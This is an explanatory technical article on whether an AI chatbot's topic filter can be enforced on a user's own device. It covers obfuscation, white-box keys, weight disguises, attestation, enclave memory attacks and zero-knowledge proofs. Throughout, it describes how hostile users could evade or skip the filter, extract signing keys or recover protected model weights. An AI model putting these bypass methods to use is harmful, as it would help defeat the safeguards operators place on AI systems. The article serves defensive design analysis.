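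A universal obfuscator would have to protect this program, so no universal obfuscator exists. This doesn't rule out protecting some other programs. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) points out that Barak and colleagues designed their programs to reveal their secrets to anyone who has the code, which few useful programs do. It also cites black-box obfuscators for narrow classes, such as point functions, which accept only one input value. A password check is a point function. The program can store a hard-to-reverse hash of the password and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types.

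Filters rarely fit these classes. A point function stays secret only if nobody can guess the input it accepts, but forbidden keywords are ordinary words, so someone with the hashed list could test a whole dictionary against it in seconds. A topic filter fits even less well, since it routinely accepts and rejects ordinary sentences.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It concerns two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of the two they have:

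if C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x, then iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁)

For example, suppose one program computes (x + 1)² and another computes x² + 2x + 1. They always give the same output, so after indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a user can't tell which formula a program contains. The counterexample doesn't rule out iO, because C and Z give different outputs on input a.

This definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. But according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient iO is equivalent to the best obfuscation possible. Suppose P* is a version of the travel filter that hides its rules as well as any program can. The operator has never seen P*, but iO applied to the operator's version is indistinguishable from iO applied to P*, provided the two are padded to the same size. The obfuscated P* reveals no more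 than P* does, so the operator's obfuscated filter hides the rules just as well.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would be easy if computing time and storage were unlimited. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a survey, mentions replacing a program with a table of all its outputs, since two programs that behave alike have the same table. For prompts of 20 characters, using only letters and spaces, that table would need about 4 × 10²⁸ rows.

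For years, every efficient construction relied on an assumption that its designers had invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which they presented at a conference in 2021, replaced these with four assumptions that cryptographers already used for other purposes:

- In certain pairs of mathematical groups, nobody can distinguish the triple gˣ, gʸ, gˣʸ from gˣ, gʸ and a random element.
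- Linear equations look random if every equation contains a small error.
- Linear equations also look random if a small share of them contain large errors and the rest contain none.
- Some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

If all four assumptions hold in a strong form, against attackers who run for much longer than polynomial time, then iO provably exists for every program that can be written as a circuit of reasonable size. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about groups, but iO's computational overhead is a much more immediate obstacle.

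*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* describes early obfuscation constructions whose output grew with the 10.92th power of the original program's size, which later work reduced to the fifth power. At the fifth power, ignoring constant factors, a formula with 1,000 operations would grow to 10¹⁵ operations. Jain and colleagues' construction guarantees only that the growth is polynomial. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write that iO "remains far from practical" and attribute this to a step that recent schemes must repeat for every input bit. Their design replaces that step with matrix multiplications.

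PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a group building on such work, marks the project as 10 percent complete and lists obfuscation for at least 64 bits as a focus for 2026. If that means 64 bits of input, it covers about eight letters. A travel request of 500 letters has 4,000 bits, and a small learned filter does billions of calculations on it. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* is more optimistic and expects a tolerable overhead, but in a setting that doesn't involve hiding a neural network.

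### What an ideal obfuscator would leave undone

If the operator had a perfect black-box obfuscator for its filter, an attacker could not read the filter's rules, weights, scores or gradients. The attacker could still run the filter on any text and see whether the text is accepted or rejected.

By definition, the obfuscated filter O(F) gives the same verdict as F on every prompt, so any wording that evades F also evades O(F). The traveller can search for such a wording on the laptop, with unlimited trials that the operator cannot count. Losing the scores and gradients would slow the search, but AISI's automated attack on two server-side filters needed only verdicts.

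Obfuscating the filter F does not make it harder to bypass. If an attacker modifies the extension so that it never runs the filter, neither F nor its obfuscated version O(F) affects which prompts reach the model. Obfuscation hides how a program computes its result, but it does not force anyone to run the program or act on the result.

### A filter that signs what it accepts

Obfuscation could prevent bypass if the filter also produced something that the traveller needs and can't get elsewhere. Suppose the filter contains a secret key K and uses it to sign each prompt it accepts. The signature is a short string, Sign(K, x), that nobody can compute for a new prompt without the key. The extension now runs this program:

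P(x) = Sign(K, x) if F(x) = accept, and nothing otherwise

The server has its own copy of K and takes only prompts that arrive with the correct signature. (Cryptographers call this a message authentication code. A digital signature would also work, and the server would then need only a public key.)

The earlier proof that the server can't tell whether the filter ran assumed that the user can use everything needed to produce the message. A perfect obfuscator would make that assumption false. Someone with O(P) could do no more than someone with oracle access to P, who sees signatures only for accepted prompts. The traveller would have to forge a signature for an essay request. A prompt would again have to satisfy F(x) = accept to reach the model, and the server would check a short string instead of running the filter.

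The signature has to cover everything the model reads. If it covers only the latest message, the traveller can get "make it longer" signed and attach it to a conversation about the fall of Rome.

The scheme depends on K staying secret. If one traveller extracts K, they can sign any prompt, and if they publish K, so can everyone else. The server would not detect the misuse, because the signatures would be valid.

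Theoretical results are mixed on whether obfuscation could hide such a key. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if iO exists for all circuits, a strong form of black-box obfuscation is impossible for pseudorandom functions, the usual tool for computing such signatures. The same holds for digital signatures that generate their random choices pseudorandomly. This strong form must withstand an attacker who has extra information about the type of program, but not about the particular key.

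But the signing filter doesn't need black-box obfuscation. Sahai and Waters introduced a technique in 2014, called puncturing, with which iO is enough:

1. Take any prompt x* that F rejects, such as an essay request.
2. Make a punctured key, which signs every prompt except x* and gives no help in signing x*.
3. Put the punctured key into P in place of K. The program's behaviour doesn't change, because P never signs x* anyway.
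4. By the definition of iO, nobody can distinguish the two obfuscated programs.
5. Nobody can sign x* with the program that contains the punctured key. If someone could do it with the real program, that success would distinguish the two, which step 4 rules out.

This argument covers any rejected prompt fixed before the operator picks the key, and stronger assumptions extend it to prompts the attacker chooses later. So in principle a client-side filter could resist bypass on a laptop the attacker fully controls, without special hardware. But today nobody can run iO on a program the size of a useful filter.

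The same idea would apply if the large model ran on the laptop. The operator could obfuscate the model and the filter as a single program that outputs an answer only if the filter accepts it. With a perfect obfuscator, the traveller couldn't separate the two. That program would be far larger than the signing filter, so it would be even further from practical use.

Users can still evade the filter in every version, because P signs whatever F accepts. A traveller who finds an essay request that looks like a travel diary gets a valid signature for it. The operator may also be tempted to remove the filter on its server, since the main reason to check signatures is to avoid running that filter. If the operator keeps it, it learns almost nothing new from the signature.

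### White-box cryptography

Without practical iO, developers who need to hide a key in software use white-box cryptography, as payment apps and video services do. It merges the key with the encryption algorithm so that the key never appears in memory in readable form. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first white-box version of AES, the standard cipher, in 2002. Their design turns the cipher into lookup tables with the key built in and scrambles the values passed between them. Researchers broke the design in 2004.

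The WhibOx contests measured how long such protection lasts. Designers submitted programs with a hidden key, and anyone could try to extract it. In 2017 participants broke all 94 AES programs. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the strongest, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, lasted 28 days. In 2019 three programs survived until the deadline, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang published attacks on all three the following year. The 2021 programs hid keys for digital signatures, which makes them closer to the signing filter. Participants broke all 97, the strongest in less than two days.

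The rules limited each program's size and running time, and designers had to submit source code, so a commercial product with more layers may last longer. But the attackers were competing for little more than prestige.

Even if a white-box program kept its key secret, a traveller could still get signatures for rejected prompts. The program signs whatever text the extension passes to it, and ordinary code decides whether to pass the text on, so the traveller can change that decision. Ibrahim and colleagues did much the same to 11 Android apps when they used the apps' own code to produce the tokens that the servers required. In the theoretical construction, iO covers the filter, the decision and the signing together, so the decision is not left in ordinary code.

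### Packing, self-checks and debugger detection

Developers try to protect filter code with several layers of ordinary defenses. One is packing, which stores a program in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it when it starts. This stops an attacker who only inspects the file, but as with encrypted weights, the readable version has to be in memory while the program runs.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines encrypted models in Android apps. In a pilot study, an existing method of copying decrypted models from memory failed on nearly half of them. Some copies lacked the description of the model's inputs and outputs, and some apps used unfamiliar decryption routines. The researchers solved the first problem by recording what the app passed to the model while it ran. The unfamiliar routines remained an obstacle, so unusual protection does hinder an automated tool.

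Huang and colleagues also converted extracted models from a read-only format into an editable one, changed some weights and rebuilt the apps. The whole process worked in 327 of 403 apps (81 percent). They wanted app stores to add watermarks that would expose thieves, but the results also show that a read-only format doesn't prevent an attacker from changing a filter's weights. The 81 percent figure doesn't measure success against well-defended apps, because most models on phones have no protection and the researchers assumed an app store's permission to work around defences against rebuilt apps.

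A self-check computes a hash of the program's own code and stops the program if the hash is wrong. An attacker can remove the check, so developers add many checks that also verify each other. In 2005 Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji showed a general way to defeat such networks of checks on ordinary processors of the time, by having the checks read an intact copy of the program while the processor ran an altered one. A browser extension is even weaker, because it can inspect its own code only through a browser that the user may have modified.

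Debugger detection looks for signs that another program is inspecting or pausing this one, such as an unexpected delay between two instructions. The attacker can remove this code too, or run the program inside a simulated computer that reports normal timing. Debugger detection can also cause false alarms for honest users with slow laptops or unusual software installed.

The travel operator may not be allowed to use these techniques. Google's Chrome Web Store has banned extensions with obfuscated code since 2018, though developers may still shorten names and remove spaces. Google introduced the ban because malicious extensions were hiding their behaviour from its reviewers. The ban also benefits an honest traveller, because the coupon finder's code must be readable too.

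### Disguising a model's weights

A learned filter, or a model on the device, consists mostly of weights, and hiding weights requires different methods from hiding code. Some designs use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. On most devices this area is too small and slow to run a language model, so the designs do only the light work there. They disguise the weights, then send the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics processor, where the owner can see everything.

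Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness that many of these designs share. Let W be a matrix of weights and X the input. The isolated area hands out a disguised matrix W̃, the graphics processor computes XW̃, and the isolated area converts the result into XW. Adding a random number to every weight would hide W well, but removing the effect of those numbers would take as much work as computing XW in the first place. Designers therefore use disguises that are cheap to undo:

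- A sparse mask S changes a small share of the weights.
- A low-rank mask L changes every weight, but according to a pattern with only a few independent parts.
- Scaling D multiplies each column by its own number.
- A permutation Π changes the order of the columns.

Zhou and colleagues proved that every cheap combination of these four, in any order and number, reduces to one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

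A successful attack on this formula therefore covers the whole family, and piling on more layers of the same kinds doesn't lead outside it.

The formula largely preserves the direction of each column. If a column of W is (3, 4), scaling it by 2 gives (6, 8), which points the same way, and moving it elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change its direction. Developers usually start from a public model and adjust it slightly, so the matching column in the public model might be (3.1, 3.9), which points in almost the same direction. The attacker can use that similarity to work out where the disguised column belongs. The masks change the directions only a little, because a sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions.

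The attacker in the study owns the device and records everything the graphics processor receives, without breaking into the isolated area. They know the public model and have up to 1 percent as much labelled data as the developer used. They compare several disguised versions of the same weights to remove the masks, use the public model to restore the order of the columns, and then do a little fine-tuning.

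Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four models that classified sentences or pictures and had 86 million to 1.54 billion weights. An attacker who fine-tuned the public model with the same data averaged 62.5 percent accuracy, compared with 91.1 percent for an attacker who had the undisguised weights.

| Design | Disguises | Average accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
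| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | 90.3% |
| All four combined | All | 90.0% |

The disguises made almost no difference to this attacker, although they hindered a cruder one. An attacker who fine-tuned the disguised weights as they were got only about 40 percent, much worse than with the public model. A designer who tested only that attack would have concluded that the weights were safe.

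Many designs change the disguise every few rounds so that an attacker can't accumulate information about it. Zhou and colleagues found that more frequent changes can make the weights easier to recover, because each new disguise hides the same weights differently and their attack compares these versions. Their main experiments kept the sparse mask fixed. The researchers also outline an attack on designs that change the mask along with everything else, but they report no test results for it.

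Zhou and colleagues then proposed two stronger disguises, which mix each column with another and do the same to the rows. Against the same attack, the stolen copy's average accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, about what the attacker could get from the public model alone. The copy still beat the public model on some of the nine tests. In judging the tone of film reviews, for example, it scored 66.9 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for the public model. More importantly, they explicitly claim no general security for the new disguises and didn't test them against an attack adapted to them. Earlier designs also lacked such a test until somebody attacked them.

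The protection also adds delay. In the prototype, one block of a small language model took about 900 milliseconds with either the new disguises or ArrowCloak. The graphics processor's calculations took about 5 milliseconds, and moving data and undoing the disguise took most of the rest. The model has 12 such blocks, so a full pass would take roughly 11 seconds. An optimised version would be faster, but it would need to be about a hundred times faster for a filter that should return a result within a tenth of a second.

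These experiments used classifiers, so they are more relevant to a filter than to a chatbot. They cover targets like a travel filter adapted from a public model. A model trained from scratch and never published would be harder to attack this way, because the attacker would have nothing to match the columns with.

### Language models as reverse engineers

Breaking protected code has traditionally taken rare skill and patience, and language models may reduce the need for both. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025), Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi tested seven commercial language models on machine-level code obfuscated with three common techniques, separately and together. Some models removed a single layer of obfuscation without help, while others failed completely. The easiest technique to undo was adding fake branches that never run. No model succeeded when all three techniques were combined.

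That is weak reassurance now, because the models tested date from early 2025 and later ones are much better at programming. The test also measured models working largely on their own, whereas an attacker can give a model a debugger and let it check each guess by running the program, or do the difficult parts by hand and leave the tedious ones to the model. NeuroDeX, a program by Li and colleagues that reverse-engineers compiled models, combines a language model with conventional analysis in this way. Older break times, including those from the WhibOx contests, therefore probably overestimate how long an attacker would need today.

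### When delay is enough

Obfuscation can still be worthwhile if the operator only needs to delay attackers. Computer games are the best example, since they earn much of their money soon after release. In a 2024 study of games protected by Denuvo, a commercial anti-tampering product, William Volckmann estimated that an early break reduced revenue by about 20 percent, while a break after twelve weeks cost almost nothing.

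The filter is still needed after twelve weeks, so the operator has to renew the protection. With a signing filter, it could release a new key every week. Suppose the server accepts the old key for three more days to give honest travellers time to update. Each key then works for ten days. If attackers need more than ten days to extract a key, they never get one in time. If they need five days, hostile users have a working key for five days out of every seven.

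The protection depends on how long attackers take to break each new version, which is usually less time than they needed for the first. Once they understand the design, they can reuse their tools, as researchers did when they followed TOM-Skype's keyword lists through successive updates. An update that changes only the key may take them minutes to break. The operator would also have to change how the program hides the key every week, without breaking the extension for honest users.

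Renewal works only if the operator can disable the old version. The server can refuse an old signature, but the operator cannot recall a model that runs on the traveller's laptop or undo the disclosure of the filter's rules. For instance, after an outside researcher published the contents of Apple's encrypted rule files, a new encryption key could not make those copies secret again.

Breaking one copy must also not break all the others. Suppose that extracting a key takes €2,000 worth of work, and that 500 hostile users would each save €20 on essays. If every extension has the same key, one extraction is worth €10,000 to them together, so somebody will probably do it. With a different key in each extension, each user would have to spend €2,000 to save €20. This protection fails if an attacker can turn the first extraction into a program that works on any copy, because the cost per user then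 falls to almost nothing. The operator therefore also needs to vary how the copies hide their keys.

With separate keys, the operator can also revoke a broken key if it notices the break. To detect breaks, it could run the filter again on a random 1 percent of the signed prompts that reach the server. If the filter rejects a correctly signed prompt, somebody has extracted the key or altered the program. A traveller who sends 300 such prompts has a 95 percent chance of getting caught (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), while the server does only 1 percent of the work of filtering everything. The operator could run the same spot checks without signatures, though, since an unmodified extension would not have sent those prompts either. The signature only forces the traveller to break the extension's protection before sending the first one.

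## Proving to a server that the filter ran

The signing filter can't reliably prevent bypass because ordinary software has so far been unable to hide its key for long. Two other methods aim to give the operator evidence from the traveller's laptop of execution integrity, the assurance that a stated program ran unaltered on a stated input. Attestation uses a key stored in the laptop's hardware, where the traveller is not supposed to be able to read it. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and needs no key hidden from the traveller.

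### What the evidence must cover

Suppose the operator's server accepts a request only if it arrives with evidence that the topic filter ran. The evidence has to tie together the filter, the text it examined, its verdict, the request that the server will act on, and a challenge, which is a random number that the server sends beforehand and accepts only once. The table shows what a traveller who wants free essays can do if the evidence omits one of these.

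| Missing from the evidence | What the traveller does |
|---|---|
| The filter | Runs a filter that accepts everything, and truthfully proves that a filter accepted the essay request |
| The text | Runs the genuine filter on a question about hotels and presents the result as evidence for the essay request |
| The verdict | Runs the genuine filter on the essay request, gets a rejection and proves that the filter ran |
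| The request | Proves that the filter accepted a particular question about hotels, then attaches the proof to an encrypted request for an essay |
| The challenge | Gets one request approved, then sends it a thousand times or publishes it for others to send |

If the server can read the request, it can easily check that the filter examined the same text. If the request is encrypted, the evidence itself must show that the text inside is the text the filter accepted.

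When using cryptographic proofs, it is easy to forget to specify which filter must run. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes schemes in which a company proves that a language model produced an answer. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. The proof shows that some weights match the commitment and produce the answer. However, the company chose those weights and could have picked ones that make the computation trivial. The travel operator can avoid this problem by computing the commitment to its own filter and rejecting proofs about any other filter.

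### Attestation step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the usual attestation procedure. With a challenge added, it would work like this for the travel filter:

1. The chip's maker puts a private key k in the hardware and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The server sends a challenge N.
3. The hardware loads the program that contains the filter into an enclave (another name for a trusted execution environment) and computes a hash of the code. This hash, m, is the measurement.
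4. The program runs the filter on the text x and gets a verdict v. It then computes a hash d that covers the challenge, the request containing x, and the verdict.
5. The hardware signs the measurement and the hash.
6. The server checks the certificate and the signature, compares m with the measurement of the genuine filter, and recomputes d.

In symbols, the server receives:

d = Hash(N, request, v) and σ = Sign(k, (m, d))

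If an attacker changes one line of the filter, its hash changes. If they swap the response after the check, it no longer matches the hash of the approved one. They can't sign a corrected report without the signing key. Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code, the attestation and the approved response in turn, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Those tests show that the software compares hashes correctly, but they didn't include attacks on the hardware.

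Ordinary code on the laptop could also ask the enclave for a signed report and then present it on a connection that the enclave doesn't control. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) therefore includes the enclave's connection key in the signed report, along with the challenge.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, outsiders can rely on a measurement only if they can trace it to source code that somebody has audited and that anyone can rebuild into exactly the same file. The travel operator doesn't have this problem, because it wrote the filter. But the measurement describes the code only as it was when loaded, so if a flaw lets the traveller take over the program later, the hardware will still sign reports with the same measurement.

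*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved measurements. If the operator fixes a hole in the filter but leaves the old version on the list, hostile users will keep running it.

### What phones and browsers offer

Apple and Google already offer app developers a simpler kind of attestation. With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's chip. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device, and the app then uses the key to sign its requests.

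The operator has to infer that the filter ran, because App Attest doesn't report it. If the app is genuine and its code signs only requests that the filter accepted, then a signed request must have passed the filter. This is the signing filter again, with its key in hardware. The inference fails if the traveller can alter the app while it runs. iOS normally prevents this, but Apple acknowledges in its documentation that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system. On such a device, the traveller could make the genuine app sign an essay request, much as Ibrahim and colleagues used Android apps' own code to produce tokens.

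Google's Play Integrity does a similar job on Android. The app sends a hash of its request to Google's service and gets back a verdict, which it passes to the operator. The verdict covers whether Google Play recognises the app and whether the phone runs a Google-certified version of Android. The strictest level requires hardware-backed evidence and recent security updates. Hobbyists have still passed the checks on modified phones, sometimes using attestation keys that had leaked from other devices.

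Play Integrity also rejects some uncompromised phones. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, fails the stricter levels because Google has not certified it. Its developers point out that Android's hardware attestation can identify GrapheneOS, so an app developer could choose to accept it.

Web pages have no equivalent. In 2023 engineers at Google proposed one, called Web Environment Integrity. A page would have asked an outside party, such as the maker of the operating system, to vouch for the browser's environment with a signed token. Mozilla and smaller browser makers, including Brave and Vivaldi, objected that websites could use the tokens to block any browser or system that the large companies did not approve.

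The engineers had anticipated this and suggested that browsers might withhold the token on a small random share of visits, so that any website requiring one would turn away some legitimate users. But an operator that accepts visits without a token gets no guarantee, because a hostile user can claim to be in the random share. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a narrower one for web content inside Android apps. The original proposal would have helped the travel operator little anyway, because it was not meant to interfere with browser extensions, and the filter is part of an extension.

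| Method | Whom the operator must trust | What the evidence covers | Who can't supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Attest | Apple, and iOS on the user's device | A genuine app's key signed this request | Users of other makers' devices |
| Play Integrity | Google and the phone's maker | Google's verdict on the app and the phone | Users of Android versions that Google has not certified |
| Web Environment Integrity (abandoned) | The party that vouches for the browser | The browser's environment, but not its extensions | Users of browsers or systems that no accepted party vouches for |
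| An enclave that runs the filter | The chip's maker | This filter accepted this text | Users whose device has no suitable enclave |

Each method rejects people because of the system they use, which is a poor guide to whether they are hostile. Suppose 300 of 10,000 travellers have a system that can't supply the evidence, and 15 of the 300 want free essays. If the operator refuses all 300, it loses 285 honest customers, and the other 15 can return with an ordinary phone and look for wording that the filter accepts. The operator would do better to run the filter on its server for everyone who doesn't supply the evidence.

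### Filters inside enclaves

Most travellers' devices can't provide evidence about the filter itself, which is stronger than evidence about the app around it. Intel dropped SGX, its enclave for ordinary programs, from new consumer processors in 2021. Phone makers generally reserve a phone's protected areas for their own software, such as fingerprint checks.

A protected area is also usually too small to hold a language model, so *AttestLLM* (2025) runs the model outside the protected area and uses code inside it to check the model. At regular intervals, this code checks a few randomly chosen layers for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the genuine weights. It stops the app if the answer to a check arrives late. Software beneath the operating system also monitors the model's memory and blocks the app if anything changes it.

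This could show that the genuine filter is in memory, but not what the app did with the filter's verdict. A hostile user could leave the weights unchanged and ignore the verdict. To rule that out, the evidence would also have to cover the verdict and the request.

The closest 2026 work to an attested filter, by Jin and colleagues, covers the response as well as the code. However, it lets the developer of an AI agent prove to users, rather than to a server, that a published filter checked the agent's answers. Without this proof, the developer could claim to run a filter but skip it. The filter and the agent run in the same program, inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud, and the program passes every message through the filter.

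The enclave made the filters and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower. Signing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical one that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the filter and all its supporting software had to fit in the enclave's memory.

One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside company's servers, not in the enclave. The attestation therefore showed that the published code had called Llama Guard, but users had to trust the company to run it. The filter caught only 54 percent of unsafe texts, and 41 percent of the texts it flagged were safe. Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise the system as proof of safety, partly because a malicious developer can study the published filter and find ways past it.

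### Attackers who hold the machine

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. In each one, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory.

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 worth of parts to defeat both companies' enclaves on machines with DDR4 memory, the older of the two common kinds.
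- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestations.
- TEE.fail, from a team that also included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended such attacks to machines with the newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

The processors encrypt their memory, but to keep large memories fast, the designers left out some protections, such as a reliable way to detect that someone has replaced current data with an older copy. In the machines that WireTap and TEE.fail attacked, encrypting the same data at the same address also always gave the same result, so an observer could recognise repeats.

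Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their enclaves are designed to prevent. Whoever runs the machine therefore has to keep attackers away from it, as Anderson also assumed in 1972. A cloud company can do this with guards and locked rooms. When a filter runs on a hostile user's laptop, the person it is meant to restrain has physical access to the memory.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that contains the genuine filter's measurement without running the filter. They can also sign reports for other people's requests, until the maker discovers the theft and revokes the key. Spending $1,000 on a key wouldn't be worthwhile for one free essay, but it could be if the key serves hundreds of hostile users.

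These results concern server processors, so they don't show that the protected areas in phones are equally weak. A phone's memory is often in the same package as its processor, which makes the memory harder to reach. But protections on phones have failed too, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around the isolation meant to protect on-device models.

### When the server proves itself to the client

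Attestation is better suited to letting a device check a server than the reverse, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses it that way. When a request is too difficult for the model on an iPhone or Mac, the device sends it to Apple's servers. The device first checks an attestation of the server's software and encrypts the request so that only a server running that software can read it. Apple publishes the programs its servers run so that researchers can examine them. An outside company relays the traffic to hide the user's network address.

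A user who distrusts the server can't access its memory, because the machine is in Apple's data centre. But the user has to trust Apple not to attack its own hardware.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely the system matches Apple's description. It confirms that Apple's devices use the published protocol. But Apple has released only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from it. So although a device can confirm that a server runs a published program, researchers have to reverse-engineer the program to learn what it does.

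Dittmar and colleagues also found missing checks. Each request carries a one-time token, which shows, without identifying the owner, that the device may use the service. The researchers used the same token two to five times before the servers refused it. The servers also didn't check the signature on a second, longer-lived token, although Apple's published code contains that check. Neither gap let the researchers in without a valid one-time token. The travel operator could make the same mistake with its challenges, because a one-time number prevents replay only if every server that might receive it tracks which numbers have been used.

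Apple had much less success controlling the client. Private Cloud Compute is meant to accept requests only from Apple's own software, for jobs such as summarising e-mails. Dittmar and colleagues switched off some of the protections on their own Mac, sent requests of their choice and built a chatbot. The tokens sent with the requests showed that they came from an eligible device, but not that Apple's software had written them.

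A server of this kind could also run a filter. The traveller couldn't skip or alter the filter, and the operator couldn't read the text it examined. The operator would have to pay for the computing, but this arrangement would provide much of the privacy people want from a client-side filter without relying on a hostile user's laptop.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of filtering

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For a client-side filter, the hidden data is the prompt. Suppose the traveller sends an encrypted request through a gateway that must enforce the topic filter but can't read the request. The procedure would be:

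1. The gateway publishes the filter F and sends a challenge N.
2. The client picks a random number r and computes a commitment to the prompt, c = Commit(x, r). The commitment hides x, and the client can't later claim that it contains a different text.
3. The client encrypts the prompt with a key K to get the request C.
4. The client makes a proof π, tied to N, that it knows x, r and K for which all of the following hold:

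c = Commit(x, r), F(x) = accept, and C is the encryption of x under K

5. The gateway checks π and forwards C only if the proof is valid.

The traveller can read, pause and change every program involved, but no known method would let them make a valid proof of a false statement in a reasonable time. The client holds no secret that protects the operator, so it doesn't need to be obfuscated. K and r protect the traveller's own privacy, so the traveller gains nothing by extracting them.

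To make such a proof, the client first turns the filter into equations. Suppose that one step tests whether a character is the same as a forbidden one. Let u be the difference between their numeric codes, and let y be the answer, which should be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, give two equations for this test, with an extra number w that the client chooses:

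y × u = 0 and w × u = 1 − y

If the characters match, u is 0, so the left side of the second equation is 0 and y must be 1. If they differ and u is, for example, 5, the first equation makes y equal to 0, and the client satisfies the second with w = 1/5. No choice of w lets the client give the wrong answer. A complete filter becomes thousands or billions of such equations, and the proof shows, without revealing the numbers, that they all hold.

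*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) is the precedent for this use. A middlebox is a machine on a network that inspects passing traffic, such as a school's web filter. Many schools block sites by reading the lookups that turn a site's name into a numeric address, but browsers have begun to encrypt those lookups. In the paper's scheme, the browser proves that each encrypted lookup names no site on the school's blocklist, so the school can enforce the list without seeing which sites its pupils visit.

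The hardest part was tying the proof to the request. The standard encryption for web traffic sometimes makes it possible to find two keys that decrypt the same message into two different texts. A pupil could then send one text and prove something about the other. Grubbs and colleagues prevented this by including in the proof the messages the browser and server use to agree on a key, because those messages are consistent with only one key.

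The proofs were 128 bytes long and took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Making them took about 14 seconds when a connection opened and 3 to 8 seconds for each later message. The client also had to store hundreds of megabytes of data.

Two years later, Zombie reduced the delay to less than 300 milliseconds per lookup, though the proofs grew to about 30 kilobytes. Most of the work in producing a proof comes from the encryption, and the client can do much of it while the user is idle because it doesn't depend on the message. Zombie can also avoid the delay by letting a message through and checking the proof afterwards. That may suit an employer who can discipline staff later, but a forbidden message has already gone through by the time the check fails.

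Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues also proved that messages contained no text matching certain patterns, including patterns that companies use to prevent leaks of confidential data. These proofs added 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte. At that rate, it would take a client half a second to a second to prove that a 500-character travel request contained nothing shaped like a card number.

### Proofs for learned filters

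A topic filter based on a neural network needs far more equations than a pattern for card numbers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof system for language models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that this system takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 6.3 seconds for one of the two main parts of a single layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so proving that part of each layer in turn would take the client about 76 seconds.

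Proofs for larger models have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024. Solberg's system, Sable, runs on a single high-end graphics card. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its speed on a data-centre processor. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes checking only a sample of the computation.

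| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights (17 billion active), 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 s | 8 MB | – |

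FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average for a busy server. Solberg notes that FlashProve handles requests in batches of 24, and a full batch takes almost four minutes at 110 tokens a second. It also needs about 290 gigabytes of system memory, more than any traveller's laptop has.

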